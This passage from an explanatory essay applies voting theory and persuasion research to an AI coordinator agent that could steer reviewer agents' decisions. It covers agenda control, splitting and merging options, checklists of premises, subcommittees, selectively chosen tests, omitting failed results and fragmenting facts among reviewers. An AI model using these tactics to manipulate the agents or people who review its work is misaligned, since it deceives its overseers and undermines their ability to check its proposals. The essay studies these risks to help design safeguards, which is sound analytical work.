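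With a short list of options, whether a decision is manipulable depends on everyone's rankings, including the coordinator's, so there is no general answer. With options spread over a continuous space, it depends heavily on the number of dimensions. On one dimension, the coordinator can't improve on any option between its own ideal and the middle voter's. On two, there are always some options it can't improve on if its ideal lies outside the area that the voters' ideals enclose. With three or more dimensions and distance-based preferences, Ali and colleagues prove that almost every arrangement of ideal points is manipulable.

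The proof starts from any policy other than the coordinator's ideal. A majority nearly always likes at least one of the small changes that leave the coordinator almost indifferent. Adding a small step toward the coordinator's ideal more than makes up for the coordinator's slight loss and still keeps the majority. Given enough rounds, repeating this brings the policy as close to the coordinator's ideal as it wishes. This works even if the voters nearly agree with one another and the coordinator wants something far from what any of them want, a case in which a fixed agenda would have kept the outcome near the default.

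This gives a coordinator a reason to bundle issues. If the reviewers are deciding on cost and downtime, adding a third question can let the coordinator manipulate the whole package, even if the default on that question is already what it wants.

Side payments have a similar effect. If the coordinator can move something valuable from one voter to the others, it can always find a majority that gains along with it. Where *k* of *n* votes are enough to pass a proposal, the coordinator can get its favorite outcome in *n*/(*n* − *k*) rounds, rounded up. It needs three rounds with three reviewers under majority rule, and also with any larger group that requires no more than a two-thirds majority. The formula does not apply under unanimity, where each voter has a veto. In an agent system, the payments might be shares of a computing budget or places in a work queue. A coordinator that only writes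 proposals about a patch has no such payments to offer.

The theorem also assumes that everyone knows everyone else's preferences. The coordinator must know what will pass, and the voters must know what the coordinator would do next. This is a strong assumption even for small groups. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) points out that a proposer who might have misjudged the later rounds has reason to hedge by offering a nearly equal split.

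Finally, nobody else may make proposals, but sharing that right doesn't necessarily spread the power. *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining* (Ali, Bernheim and Fan, 2014) studies groups in which the proposer changes from round to round. If members can rule out enough of the next round's possible proposers in advance, the first proposer takes the entire gain.

### Why deadlines help the coordinator

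A coordinator that is free to reopen any decision may be weaker than one that has to stop. In *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, Diermeier and Fong (2011) found this to be true of a single permanent proposer who can keep returning to an issue.

Diermeier and Fong illustrate this in a 2010 draft with three players dividing ten one-dollar coins. The first player makes all the proposals and also votes, and the default split is 3, 3 and 4. If only one proposal is allowed, the first player offers 7, 3 and 0, and the second player agrees because they lose nothing. But if the first player can propose again after that split passes, the third player has nothing left to lose and would not oppose a split of 10, 0 and 0. To protect their own share, the second player therefore refuses any deal that leaves the third with less than 3, and the result is 4, 3 and 3.

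*Bargaining over an endogenous agenda* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2014) models a committee that keeps amending a default until the proposers can't or won't change it further. It concludes that a player may prefer not to have the chance to propose at all.

Ali and colleagues apply this open-ended procedure to the four-option example. If x became the default, the coordinator would then replace it with w. A majority prefers y to w, so once y is the default, voters reject w, and they also reject x because it would lead to w. The coordinator would settle for x, but it can't convince voters that it would stop there. A final round solves this problem because the coordinator can't replace x afterward.

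| Rounds of voting | Outcome if the default is z | Outcome if the default is y |
|---|---|---|
| One | y | x |
| Two | x | w |
| Three or more, with a known end | w | w |
| No fixed end | y | y |

They prove that the pattern is general. Extra rounds never hurt the coordinator as long as their number is finite, and an unlimited number is never better for it than a single round. The deadline doesn't have to be known at the start, and when side payments are possible, three rounds' notice is enough under majority rule. A coordinator without a deadline would therefore gain from inventing one, for example by declaring a crisis.

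Agent systems often run under a limit on steps, time or cost, and this limit can serve as the deadline if the voters know about it. A coordinator that decides when to announce the final vote also controls the deadline.

### Whether language-model voters look ahead

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou et al., June 2026) addresses part of this question with a benchmark of 600 small elections, each with five voters and three to five candidates. A model receives its true ranking of the candidates, the other four ballots, the tie-breaking order and one of five voting rules, and then casts a ballot. In half the elections, the model could get a winner it prefers by voting insincerely. A program tries every possible ballot, so the scoring is exact. Four versions of the prompt ask the model to vote sincerely, to get the best winner it can, to remember that honest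 voting matters, or to act as an expert in voting theory.

The paper reports no results for language models, but it gives three reference rates for elections in which an insincere ballot would get the voter a better outcome than a sincere one. A voter that is always sincere finds such a ballot 0% of the time, one that picks a valid ballot at random finds one 22% of the time, and a perfect strategist always finds one. The random rate varies by rule, from 13% under the Borda count, which awards points by rank, to 30% under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the weakest candidate. These rates help in interpreting later tests, because a model that found advantageous ballots a fifth of the time could simply be voting at random.

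Even with model results, we would learn little from the benchmark about sequences of votes. The model casts one ballot and is given all the others. A strategic voter facing the coordinator must predict how others will vote in future rounds and what the coordinator will propose in each.

The indirect evidence leans toward models voting sincerely, at least by default. Hoshino and colleagues had models submit rankings to systems that assign applicants to places, such as pupils to schools. Under two of these systems, the models reported their true preferences considerably more often than human subjects had. One of the two, deferred acceptance, never rewards an applicant for lying, so honesty is also good strategy there, but the other can reward lying. A third system also never rewards lying, yet it did not always get more honest reports than the one that sometimes does, so the models' honesty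 didn't reliably follow the incentives.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested eight models in a game where an adviser knows a number and wants the listener to act on a slightly higher one. By default, the models reported the number plus the amount they wanted to add, which a listener can easily subtract. When the prompt told them how many categories the strategic solution uses, the reasoning models could work that solution out, and the strongest gave it in 84 to 99 percent of its messages. The other models never did. Strategic messages mostly left the adviser worse off in this game, so the results don't show what the models would do when vagueness benefits the adviser. They suggest, though, that a few words in a reviewer's instructions could change its voting strategy.

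Looking several moves ahead is a separate difficulty. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a method for improving how language models play games, reports that a model's imagined continuations of a game can be unsupported in up to 65 percent of cases. A reviewer that tries to vote strategically could therefore mispredict what will happen after its vote.

The four-option example would directly test whether voters are sincere or strategic. The coordinator can reach w either way, but in the second vote, voter 2 supports x and voter 3 opposes it if they vote sincerely, and they do the reverse if they vote strategically. None of these studies includes a sequence like this.

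Whether voters are sincere or strategic might not matter much if they are all the same kind, since the coordinator gets w either way. Mixed panels are harder to predict. Ali and colleagues leave them as an open question, but suspect that the result depends on whether voters differ in how far they look ahead. Their own example supports this. If only voter 3 is strategic and it knows that the other two are sincere, it votes against y in the first two rounds, even though y is its favorite, because an early y would later be replaced by w or x. With one round left, y is the best outcome the coordinator can still get, so it proposes y. Voters 2 and 3 accept, and the coordinator ends up with its third choice.

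## Choosing which options and questions reach a vote

A coordinator that decides what the voters vote on can steer the result without controlling the order of votes. It can add or drop options, split one option into several, merge several into one, or replace a single question with several narrower ones. Any of these can change the result even with only one round of voting and no change in anyone's preferences.

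### Splitting and merging options

Suppose nine reviewers must decide whether to release a new version of the shop's login. Five want to stop the release and four want to deploy it. The coordinator then lists two ways to stop, pausing for a month or canceling the project.

| Number of reviewers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Deploy | Pause | Cancel |
| 3 | Pause | Cancel | Deploy |
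| 2 | Cancel | Pause | Deploy |

Under *plurality voting*, each voter picks one option and the option with the most votes wins, even without a majority. Deploying now wins with four votes, against three for pausing and two for canceling, but it would lose a two-way vote against either of them. Pausing is the Condorcet winner because it would beat both deploying now and, by seven votes to two, canceling.

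The coordinator can cause this without intending to. If one worker suggested a pause and another suggested cancellation, copying both onto the ballot would be enough. The reviewers who want to stop could all agree to vote for pausing, but they would have to anticipate the problem and know how the others planned to vote.

Merging the two versions restores the majority for stopping, but someone must then decide what "stop" means. If the coordinator decides, it could choose to cancel the project, which seven of the nine reviewers like less than a pause. It could get the same result by leaving pausing off the ballot, since canceling would beat deploying five to four. The shop's coordinator did something similar when it dropped the second login step.

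### Immune, vulnerable and resistant rules

In 1992 Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick began the formal study of such changes with *How hard is it to control an election?* They imagined a chair who knows every voter's ranking and can't alter it, but who can add or remove options or voters, or hold the election in stages. They asked when the chair can make a chosen option the sole winner. In *Anyone but Him* (2005), Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe asked instead when the chair can stop a chosen option from being the sole winner.

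Both papers sort voting rules into three classes:

- A rule is *immune* to a kind of change if the chair can never get the desired result that way.
- It is *vulnerable* if the chair sometimes can, and a fast algorithm can tell when.
- It is *resistant* if the chair sometimes can, but telling when is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every large case.

In the results below, an option wins under Condorcet voting only if it is a Condorcet winner. If there is none, nothing wins.

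| Change to the ballot | Chair's aim | Plurality voting | Condorcet voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add options | Make an option win | Resistant | Immune |
| Add options | Stop an option winning | Resistant | Vulnerable |
| Delete options | Make an option win | Resistant | Vulnerable |
| Delete options | Stop an option winning | Resistant | Immune |

The Condorcet results follow from the definition. A new option doesn't undo any existing defeat, so adding options can't turn a losing option into a Condorcet winner, as *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) points out. Deleting options can, because the chair can remove everything that beats the chair's favorite. But deletion can't hurt an existing Condorcet winner, since it still beats whatever is left.

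That last immunity protects less against a coordinator than it seems to. Hemaspaandra and colleagues don't let the chair delete the option the chair wants to defeat, because the task would then be trivial, but a coordinator that drafts the ballot can leave that option off.

Adding an option can also leave a group without a Condorcet winner. Suppose the coordinator adds a trial release to a tenth of the shop's customers. The four reviewers who want to deploy rank the trial second. So do the two who want to cancel, who prefer it to pausing because they expect a trial to expose the software's faults. The three who want to pause rank it last because they don't want to maintain two versions. The trial now beats pausing six to three, pausing beats deploying five to four, and deploying beats the trial seven to two. Canceling still loses to pausing, so every option loses to at least one other and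 there is no Condorcet winner. If the full release goes ahead unless the reviewers agree on something else, the coordinator has secured it by adding an option that nobody ranks first.

*Approval voting*, in which each voter says yes or no to every option and the option with the most yeses wins, handles the original split better. If the five reviewers who want to stop say yes to both pausing and canceling, those options each get at least five yeses, while deploying gets only four. Hemaspaandra and colleagues prove that adding options under approval voting can't make a losing option win. However, they assume that a voter's answer on one option doesn't depend on what else is on the ballot. That assumption may not hold for a language model that approves whichever options look best compared with the rest of the list.

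### Why hardness protects small panels so little

Resistance is meant to deter a chair from tampering with the ballot by making it take too long to work out which change would succeed. It may offer little protection in small elections, because NP-completeness concerns how the work grows as elections get larger. With four options, only eleven possible ballots contain at least two of them. If there are five voters and the coordinator knows their rankings, it has to work out 55 votes to find the winner on every ballot, which a person could do with pencil and paper.

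The same search for the nine reviewers, with the trial release included, gives these results under plurality voting:

| Winner | Ballots on which it wins |
|---|---|
| Deploy | All four options; deploy, pause and cancel; deploy, pause and trial; deploy and trial |
| Cancel | Deploy, cancel and trial; deploy and cancel; cancel and trial |
| Pause | Deploy and pause; pause and cancel |
| Trial | Pause, cancel and trial; pause and trial |

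The coordinator can get any of the four options chosen, and has at least two ballots to choose from in each case.

A long list of options doesn't necessarily make control difficult if there are few voters. *Elections with Few Voters* (Chen, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2014) shows that under plurality voting with any fixed number of voters, all four tasks in the earlier table can be solved in time that grows only polynomially with the number of options. Some other rules are harder to control. Under the points-based Borda count, making a chosen option win by adding or deleting options is NP-hard with as few as ten voters. But that result applies only when the list of options is long, and earlier research found that control is almost always tractable when there are few options.

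Chen and colleagues argue that elections with few voters and many options are natural for software agents. One of their human examples is a hiring committee with a handful of members and hundreds of applicants. Whoever shortens the list before the vote can remove the applicants who stand in a favorite's way. People usually shorten such lists with criteria, such as a minimum number of publications, each of which removes a whole group. When the chair can only delete options in preset groups, making a chosen option win is NP-hard even with a single voter. Again, this difficulty matters only when there are many groups. A coordinator with ten possible criteria would have only 1,024 combinations to try.

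Lack of information is probably a bigger obstacle than computation, because a coordinator that doesn't know the reviewers' rankings would first have to test draft ballots on copies of the reviewers.

### Asking about the reasons instead of the decision

A coordinator can also ask voters to judge the reasons for a decision instead of the decision itself. Legal scholars found that this can reverse the outcome in courts with several judges, and called the problem the *doctrinal paradox*. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct breached it.

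| Question | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a valid contract? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did the defendant breach it? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the defendant liable? | No | No | Yes | No |

If the court votes on liability, the defendant wins two to one. If it votes on the two premises and derives the conclusion from them, the defendant loses, because each premise has a majority. Every judge is consistent, and the paradox arises because only judge 3 belongs to both majorities.

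In another of their examples, a group can reach a conclusion that none of its members accepts. Three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. They agree that this makes sense only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise has a two-to-one majority, so voting on the premises would approve the sacrifice.

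The shop's coordinator could produce the same reversal with a checklist. It might ask the three reviewers whether attackers can exploit the hole today and whether they could reach customer data, then switch the login off if each question gets a majority of yes votes. The reviewers would never vote on switching it off, and two of them might oppose it.

Changing the voting rule doesn't fully solve the problem. List and Pettit prove that if a rule accepts every combination of rational individual judgments, and treats all voters alike and all propositions alike, it can't guarantee group judgments that are complete, consistent and include everything that follows from them. A group can avoid the paradox if its members can be ordered from left to right so that the supporters of each proposition are all on one side. It can also let one person resolve conflicts, or give some questions priority and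 derive the other answers from them, as the court does when it votes on premises. Giving some questions priority works only if the members agree on which ones, and a coordinator that writes the questions may settle that without asking them.

*Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2013) treats the choice of questions as a way to manipulate a group. In the paper's example, the chair of a central bank wants the board to conclude that prices will rise, but most members think they won't. The chair withdraws the question of whether prices will rise and asks two others.

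| Member | Will prices rise? | Will the economy grow? | If it grows, will prices rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

The board approves both new propositions, which together imply that prices will rise. The analysis applies equally to a chair with a vote and an outsider without one. It shows when such an opportunity exists, but not whether anyone would take it.

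Dietrich then asks which voting rules would remove this opportunity. The strictest requirement is that changing the questions can never reverse a group judgment, even one that only follows from the group's answers. If there is more than one issue and the answers must be complete and consistent, the only rules that meet this requirement are those that let one voter decide everything and those that give the same result however people vote.

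A weaker requirement protects only conclusions that every voter accepts and answers to questions the group votes on. This would prevent the reversal in the pay example. But if the group must also adopt any full set of answers that all its members share, then for most sets of three or more issues, the only rules that meet the requirement let one voter decide everything.

The exception is a series of nested questions, such as whether prices will rise by at most 2, 3 or 4 percent. Majority votes on these questions always give consistent answers. A coordinator that has to split a question therefore has less room to steer the result if it asks about thresholds on a single scale than if it asks about separate reasons.

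### Dividing a question among subcommittees

A coordinator can divide up the voters as well as the question. Hemaspaandra and colleagues analyze a procedure in which two subcommittees each nominate an option and everyone then votes on the nominees. Under plurality voting, a chair can quickly find a division that produces the result they want, if one exists, when tied options drop out, but finding one is NP-complete when all tied options go forward.

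Plott and Merlob (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, tested a related procedure on people. Groups of ten students chose among fifteen options. As in Plott and Levine's experiments, the researchers used payments to set each student's ranking of the options. For each decision, they picked a target option and tried to get the group to choose it, but they couldn't remove options or buy votes. They divided the students into two subcommittees of five and gave each seven of the options. The remaining option, which everyone ranked last, was the default. Members could propose any option on their subcommittee's list, and each subcommittee chose one by majority rule. All ten students then voted between the two choices.

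Six of the ten students preferred option A to any rival, which made A the Condorcet winner. When the target was option K, the researchers put A and K on the same subcommittee's list. They assigned three of the four students who preferred K to A to that subcommittee, so K could beat A three to two. They arranged for the other subcommittee to favor N, which K would beat six to four in the final vote. They tried this six times, and K won every time.

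Across five targets, none of which was A, the groups chose the target in 27 of 30 decisions. In a second version, each subcommittee had a chair, and a proposal went to a vote only if the chair seconded it. This version required less knowledge of the students' preferences, since the target was always the favorite of one of the chairs. It was also less reliable, because the chair's veto often left several possible outcomes. The groups chose the target in 10 of 30 decisions, compared with 12 predicted by the theory and about two expected from picking at random among fifteen options.

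In a questionnaire afterward, 55 percent of participants called the version without chairs fair, and 80 percent thought its results accurately reflected preferences. For the version with chairs, the figures were 15 and 25 percent. So the version that steered the groups more reliably also seemed fairer to them. Plott and Merlob conclude that participants objected to the chairs' obvious advantage and didn't notice the manipulation. Their claim that participants saw the procedure as fair is based on a slim majority of 20 students, and only for the version without chairs.

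The experiment had no groups that decided without subcommittees, so the evidence that the division mattered comes from comparing the results with chance and with earlier experiments, in which ordinary majority-rule committees tended to choose the Condorcet winner. The students couldn't talk to one another, and 94.5 percent of their votes on proposals were sincere. Plott and Merlob warn that the method might fail if members coordinated across subcommittees.

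A coordinator that divides a task among subagents makes similar choices. It decides which subagent examines which options, and it may ask each one for a single recommendation. The experiments involved only people, so applying their results to a coordinator is an inference. If the subagents hear only from the coordinator, like the workers in the centralized version of *Agents that Matter*, they are separated from one another, as Plott and Merlob's method requires. The coordinator could then have one subagent choose between the two strongest options while another chooses among weak ones. One strong option would drop out early, and a weak one would reach the final comparison.

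The coordinator would usually know less about its subagents' preferences than the researchers knew about their students'. But it can write the subagents' instructions, while the researchers could only place students whose preferences stayed the same. For example, it could make patching the likely recommendation by telling the subagent that compares patching with replacement to give most weight to cost. It could also steer the result by accident. If it grouped the options by topic to avoid duplicate work, and the two best options were on the same topic, only one of them would reach the final vote.

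## Selecting and summarizing what voters read

A coordinator can change what voters believe about the options even if it does not control the ballot, its wording or the order of votes. It decides which tests to run, which findings to pass on and how to summarize the discussion. Each of these choices can shift the result, even if everything the coordinator writes is true.

### Choosing what to find out

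Suppose the shop's reviewers will approve a patch only if they think it is at least 50 percent likely to be safe, and they all currently put the likelihood at 30 percent. With no further information, they reject it. If the coordinator finds out whether the patch is safe and tells them, they approve 30 percent of the time. But a coordinator that wants approval can get it 60 percent of the time by choosing a test that passes every safe patch and some unsafe ones.

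The numbers come from Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, where a prosecutor chooses what to investigate and must report the full outcome to a judge. For 100 patches, the best test for the coordinator gives these results:

| | Safe | Unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the test | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Fails the test | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The test passes three of every seven unsafe patches and fails only unsafe ones. Half of the patches that pass are safe, which is just enough for approval. Even reviewers who know exactly how the test works and why the coordinator chose it have no reason to reject a patch that passes.

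No other test would win approval more often. If the reviewers reason correctly, their belief after the test, averaged over its possible results, must equal their starting belief, which here is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Since each approval needs a belief of at least 0.5, they can approve at most 0.3/0.5 = 60% of the time. The limit is the starting belief divided by the threshold, so reviewers who insisted on a 0.9 chance of safety would approve at most a third of the time.

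The test does not make the reviewers more accurate. If they rejected every patch, they would be right 70 times in 100. With the test, they correctly reject 40 patches and correctly approve 30, which is also 70. With full information, they would be right every time.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The voters know which test the coordinator chose.
- The coordinator can't hide or distort the outcome.
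- Everyone starts with the same belief, and the voters update it by Bayes' rule.
- Voters who are exactly indifferent approve. Without this, the coordinator would need a slightly stricter test and would get slightly less than 60 percent.

A coordinator that assigns work before it knows the answers is in much the same position as the prosecutor. If it has a worker test the patch only on new phones, it has chosen a test that some unsafe patches will pass. It might do this to save money, without having any opinion about the patch.

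The second assumption is less realistic, because the coordinator usually reads the findings before it writes the summary. Suppose each run of the test gives an unsafe patch an independent three-in-seven chance of passing. A coordinator that runs the test up to five times and reports only a pass could truthfully say "the patch passed" for about 96 percent of patches. Reviewers who thought the test had been run only once would approve all of them.

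Language models can adapt what they disclose to some extent. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) had models try to raise other models' confidence in a claim, and found that larger models' disclosure patterns came closer to what the theory predicts. It measured disclosure indirectly, by how much a model's messages varied between contexts. The models were also asked to persuade, so the result is about ability and doesn't show that a coordinator with neutral instructions would select evidence this way.

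### Persuading a majority

Partial information can lead a group of voters to approve a plan that all of them should reject. In *Persuading Voters*, Alonso and Câmara (2016) study a politician who has no vote but designs the test that the voters see. Suppose the shop is considering a new library that will save work for one of three teams and make work for the other two, and nobody yet knows which team will benefit. Each reviewer speaks for one team. Adopting the library is worth +1.1 to the team that benefits and −1 to each of the others, and rejecting it is worth 0 to everyone.

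With no information, each reviewer expects to lose 0.3 and votes no. If the coordinator reveals which team benefits, the reviewers from the other two teams vote no. If it instead names only one of the two losing teams, chosen at random, the other two reviewers each have even odds of benefiting and expect to gain 0.05, so the plan passes two to one. The coordinator can always name a losing team, so the plan always passes. Before the coordinator speaks, each reviewer expects to lose 0.3 from this arrangement.

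A unanimity rule would block the plan. The three payoffs always add up to −0.9, so no information could lead all three reviewers to expect a gain.

Alonso and Câmara prove that under simple majority rule, the politician's influence always leaves a majority of voters no better off, and sometimes worse off. This can happen even if the voters would all agree once they knew the facts. If they also rank the possible situations in the same order, from best to worst for the proposal, they all prefer unanimity to any other voting rule. A stricter rule may block some good proposals, but it forces the politician to choose a more informative test.

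### When silence counts against the coordinator

Reviewers can sometimes protect themselves by asking what the coordinator has left out. Suppose a worker has rated the patch from 1 to 5, with each rating equally likely. The coordinator is trying to convince the reviewers that the rating is high. It can show the rating or omit it, but can't change it.

If the reviewers assumed that a hidden rating was a 3, the average, a coordinator with a 4 or a 5 would reveal it. A hidden rating would then be a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so a coordinator with a 3 would reveal it too. That leaves 1 and 2, and a coordinator with a 2 would reveal it rather than have the reviewers assume 1.5. Only a 1 stays hidden, so the reviewers can infer that a hidden rating is a 1.

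Economists call this *unraveling*. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) found that buyers in such a situation expect any product information a salesman withholds to be unfavorable. Sanford Grossman published a similar result the same year.

The argument works only if the reviewers know that the rating exists. Suppose there is only an even chance that a worker rated the patch, and the coordinator can't prove that no rating exists. Of ten equally likely cases, five have no rating, and the reviewers' best guess in those is 3. The other five have one case for each rating from 1 to 5. If the coordinator hides a 1 or a 2, the reviewers see no rating in seven cases, which average about 2.6. That average is better for the coordinator than either hidden rating, so it hides both even when the reviewers are careful.

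The shop's reviewers didn't know that anyone had tested older phones, so they had no reason to notice that the summary left out the failed test. If the coordinator had to fill in a fixed list of tests, a blank would be suspicious. Such a list would not help against a coordinator that chooses a lenient test and reports it honestly, because that coordinator hides nothing.

### Facts spread among several agents

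To be suspicious of silence, voters have to think about what others may know but haven't said. Groups of language models do this poorly in experiments on *hidden profiles*, group tasks that the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus studied in 1985. In these tasks, the facts that everyone knows favor a wrong answer. Each member also has facts that nobody else has, and the group can find the right answer only by combining them. The members don't know which of their facts are shared.

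*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents must choose among three places of refuge. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has only a school without privacy, and that a mudslide blocks its walking trails. Each agent also knows a different fact: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel and leave North Hill, which still has a driveway.

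Li and colleagues gave three such tasks to people and to agents running GPT-4.1.

| Share choosing correctly | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

The human result fits earlier research. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that groups talked much more about facts they all knew than about facts only one member knew.

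Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups of agents averaged 30.1 percent after discussion, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7 percent. Gemini-2.5-Pro had the best group result, at 67.1 percent. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Within this set, however, neither larger models nor better individual reasoners reliably made better groups.

The researchers also selected the tasks to be hard for groups. GPT-4.1 generated 57 of them, and the researchers kept only tasks that it usually solved with all the facts and usually failed without them. The 30 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary teams of agents fail.

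On 18 of the tasks, Li and colleagues tried three changes to find out where the groups went wrong.

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarizes after each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents share one or two key facts and a doubt about the leading option, then weigh the evidence and vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent states all its facts in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

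The agents could use the facts once they had them, so their main failure was not sharing them. The summarizing agent is the closest of these to a coordinator. It helped one model a great deal and the other much less, but it could only repeat what the agents had already said. Instructing GPT-4.1 agents to share everything was also less effective than making them do it, and raised accuracy on the three original tasks to only 46.7 percent.

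A coordinator that has read every worker's findings could solve this problem by forwarding them all. It could also create a hidden profile by telling all three reviewers about the patch's advantages but telling each one about a different fault. Every message would be true, and the reviewers would together have all the facts. Li and colleagues' results suggest that the reviewers might well fail to combine what they know about the faults.

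An ordinary design choice could cause this. To keep messages short, a system might send security findings only to the security reviewer, cost findings only to the product reviewer and test failures only to the reliability reviewer, while sending everyone the same positive overview.

### Facilitators that repeat what people say

A coordinator may also summarize what the voters have said. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether such summaries change voters' decisions. In two studies with 879 participants, groups of three helped divide $7,200 in real donations among nine charities.

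Each group completed three rounds, with three different charities in each. Members first chose a split privately, then chatted as a group for five minutes, and then each chose a final split. The group's decision was the average of the three final splits, and groups that agreed more had more influence on the payout. In most rounds, a language model joined the chat as facilitator. It did not choose a split, so it had no vote.

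The first study, with 204 people, compared three models that had only a brief instruction to help the group agree. The second, with 675 people in 225 groups, used Gemini 2.5 Flash throughout. Each group had one round with no facilitator, one with a facilitator that summarized, and one with a "principles" facilitator. The principles facilitator watched for problems such as quick agreement without reasons and responded with questions. Both facilitators had instructions not to introduce their own ideas.

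| Second study | No facilitator | Summarizing | Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain in agreement, on a 100-point scale | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Change in the share for the Global Fund for Women, in percentage points | – | −3.8 | −5.5 |
| Messages from people per round | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| "I felt heard and understood", from 1 to 5 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The facilitators made no significant difference to agreement, the study's main outcome. There was little room for improvement, since more than half of the groups without a facilitator reached the maximum score. But both facilitators reduced the share that went to the Global Fund for Women. On average, a charity received a third of the budget in a round, so 5.5 points is about a sixth of a typical share.

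Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators did this by repeating unusual proposals, which made them seem more legitimate or gave the group a number to start from. One transcript from the first study shows how this might work. A participant called Bear proposed 40 percent for each of two animal charities and 20 percent for orphans. Another participant, Alligator, had split the money equally between the animal charities but offered to change. The facilitator restated both proposals and spelled out that Alligator's would leave nothing for the orphans. Bear then said that 50 percent each would also be fine, and the facilitator asked the members to confirm that split until all three had agreed.

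The facilitator may not have caused this result. All three people preferred animals from the start, and the facilitator asked whether anyone wanted to keep a small share for the orphans. In another conversation, a GPT-5 mini facilitator went further and offered three splits before anyone had proposed one. The first participant to respond to them wrote "option b".

The evidence for steering is weaker than the evidence on agreement. Parisi and colleagues describe their analysis of individual charities as exploratory. It involves 18 comparisons (two facilitators and nine charities), so about one would look significant at the 5 percent level by chance alone. They report no correction for this, although the Global Fund for Women result (*p* < 0.001) would remain significant under a simple correction, which lowers the threshold to about 0.003.

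Two other problems are harder to dismiss. The study compared both facilitators with the same set of rounds that had no facilitator. If the groups in those rounds were by chance unusually generous to the fund, both facilitators would appear to have reduced its share. People in the same group also mostly ended up agreeing, so a test that counted each person separately would overstate the evidence.

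The explanation is less certain than the shift itself because it comes from reading transcripts, and no condition varied how often the facilitator repeated a proposal. If repetition were the main cause, the summarizing facilitator would probably have had a larger effect than the principles facilitator, but it had a smaller one. Repeating outliers also doesn't explain why one charity in particular would lose, since an outlier can be high or low. An experiment that names the charity in advance and varies the repetition could settle both questions.

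Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator, and those who cared more about the outcome were less likely to prefer going without one. Many said that the facilitators made the discussion more inclusive. But chat turns were no more evenly distributed with a facilitator, and participants did not report feeling more heard. The students in Plott and Merlob's experiment also rated the procedure that steered them more reliably as fairer. Voters' satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether a coordinator has influenced their decision.

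### Writing a statement for the group to endorse

Sometimes the group votes on the summary itself. In 2024, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements of common ground for people who disagree. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements, for example 32. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the best statements. The members rank these statements and criticize the winner, and the system writes a revised set for another vote.

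The statements received more support than those written by human mediators, and groups were less divided afterward. The statements initially weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to the number of people who held them, but gave minority opinions more than proportional weight after the critiques.

That change counts as steering if another mediator would have led the group to a different statement, but it may be welcome. People who dislike a draft have more to criticize, so a system that responds to criticism could favor them even without a rule requiring it. The result also shows that a model doesn't always favor the majority when it summarizes, and that a second round of comments can change whose views the summaries reflect.

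In a later reassessment, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report that the predicted election contributed most to the statements' popularity. They also point out that whoever chooses the voting rule can use it to give minorities more weight. A system that can predict every member's ranking has much of the information an agenda setter needs. The Habermas Machine uses these predictions to find a statement with broad support. A coordinator with its own preference could use them to find the statement closest to its view that would still pass.

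High approval would not reveal this, because a group might endorse several quite different statements but see only a few of them. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in the 2024 system, which had no special mechanism to make its drafts represent the range of opinions, beyond avoiding exact duplicates. People can feel poorly represented by their choices even when the count is fair and the predictions are accurate.

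The prediction model can also be less accurate for some people, such as those who write in nonstandard English. In 2024, the researchers checked whether bias in the statements affected how people's beliefs changed and found no statistical relationship.

The experiments involved groups of at most five people. Tessler and colleagues warn that with 1,000 opinions, it is already hard to check whether a statement reflects what people wrote or includes opinions the model made up. Group members can't easily help check this, because they communicate only through the system.

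One proposal is to divide 1,000 people into 100 groups of ten, write a statement of each group's common ground, and then combine the statements in two further stages. People could inspect the statements at each stage, but each stage is also another round of summarizing, and an objection must be included in all three to reach the final text.

### Whether summaries lose dissent

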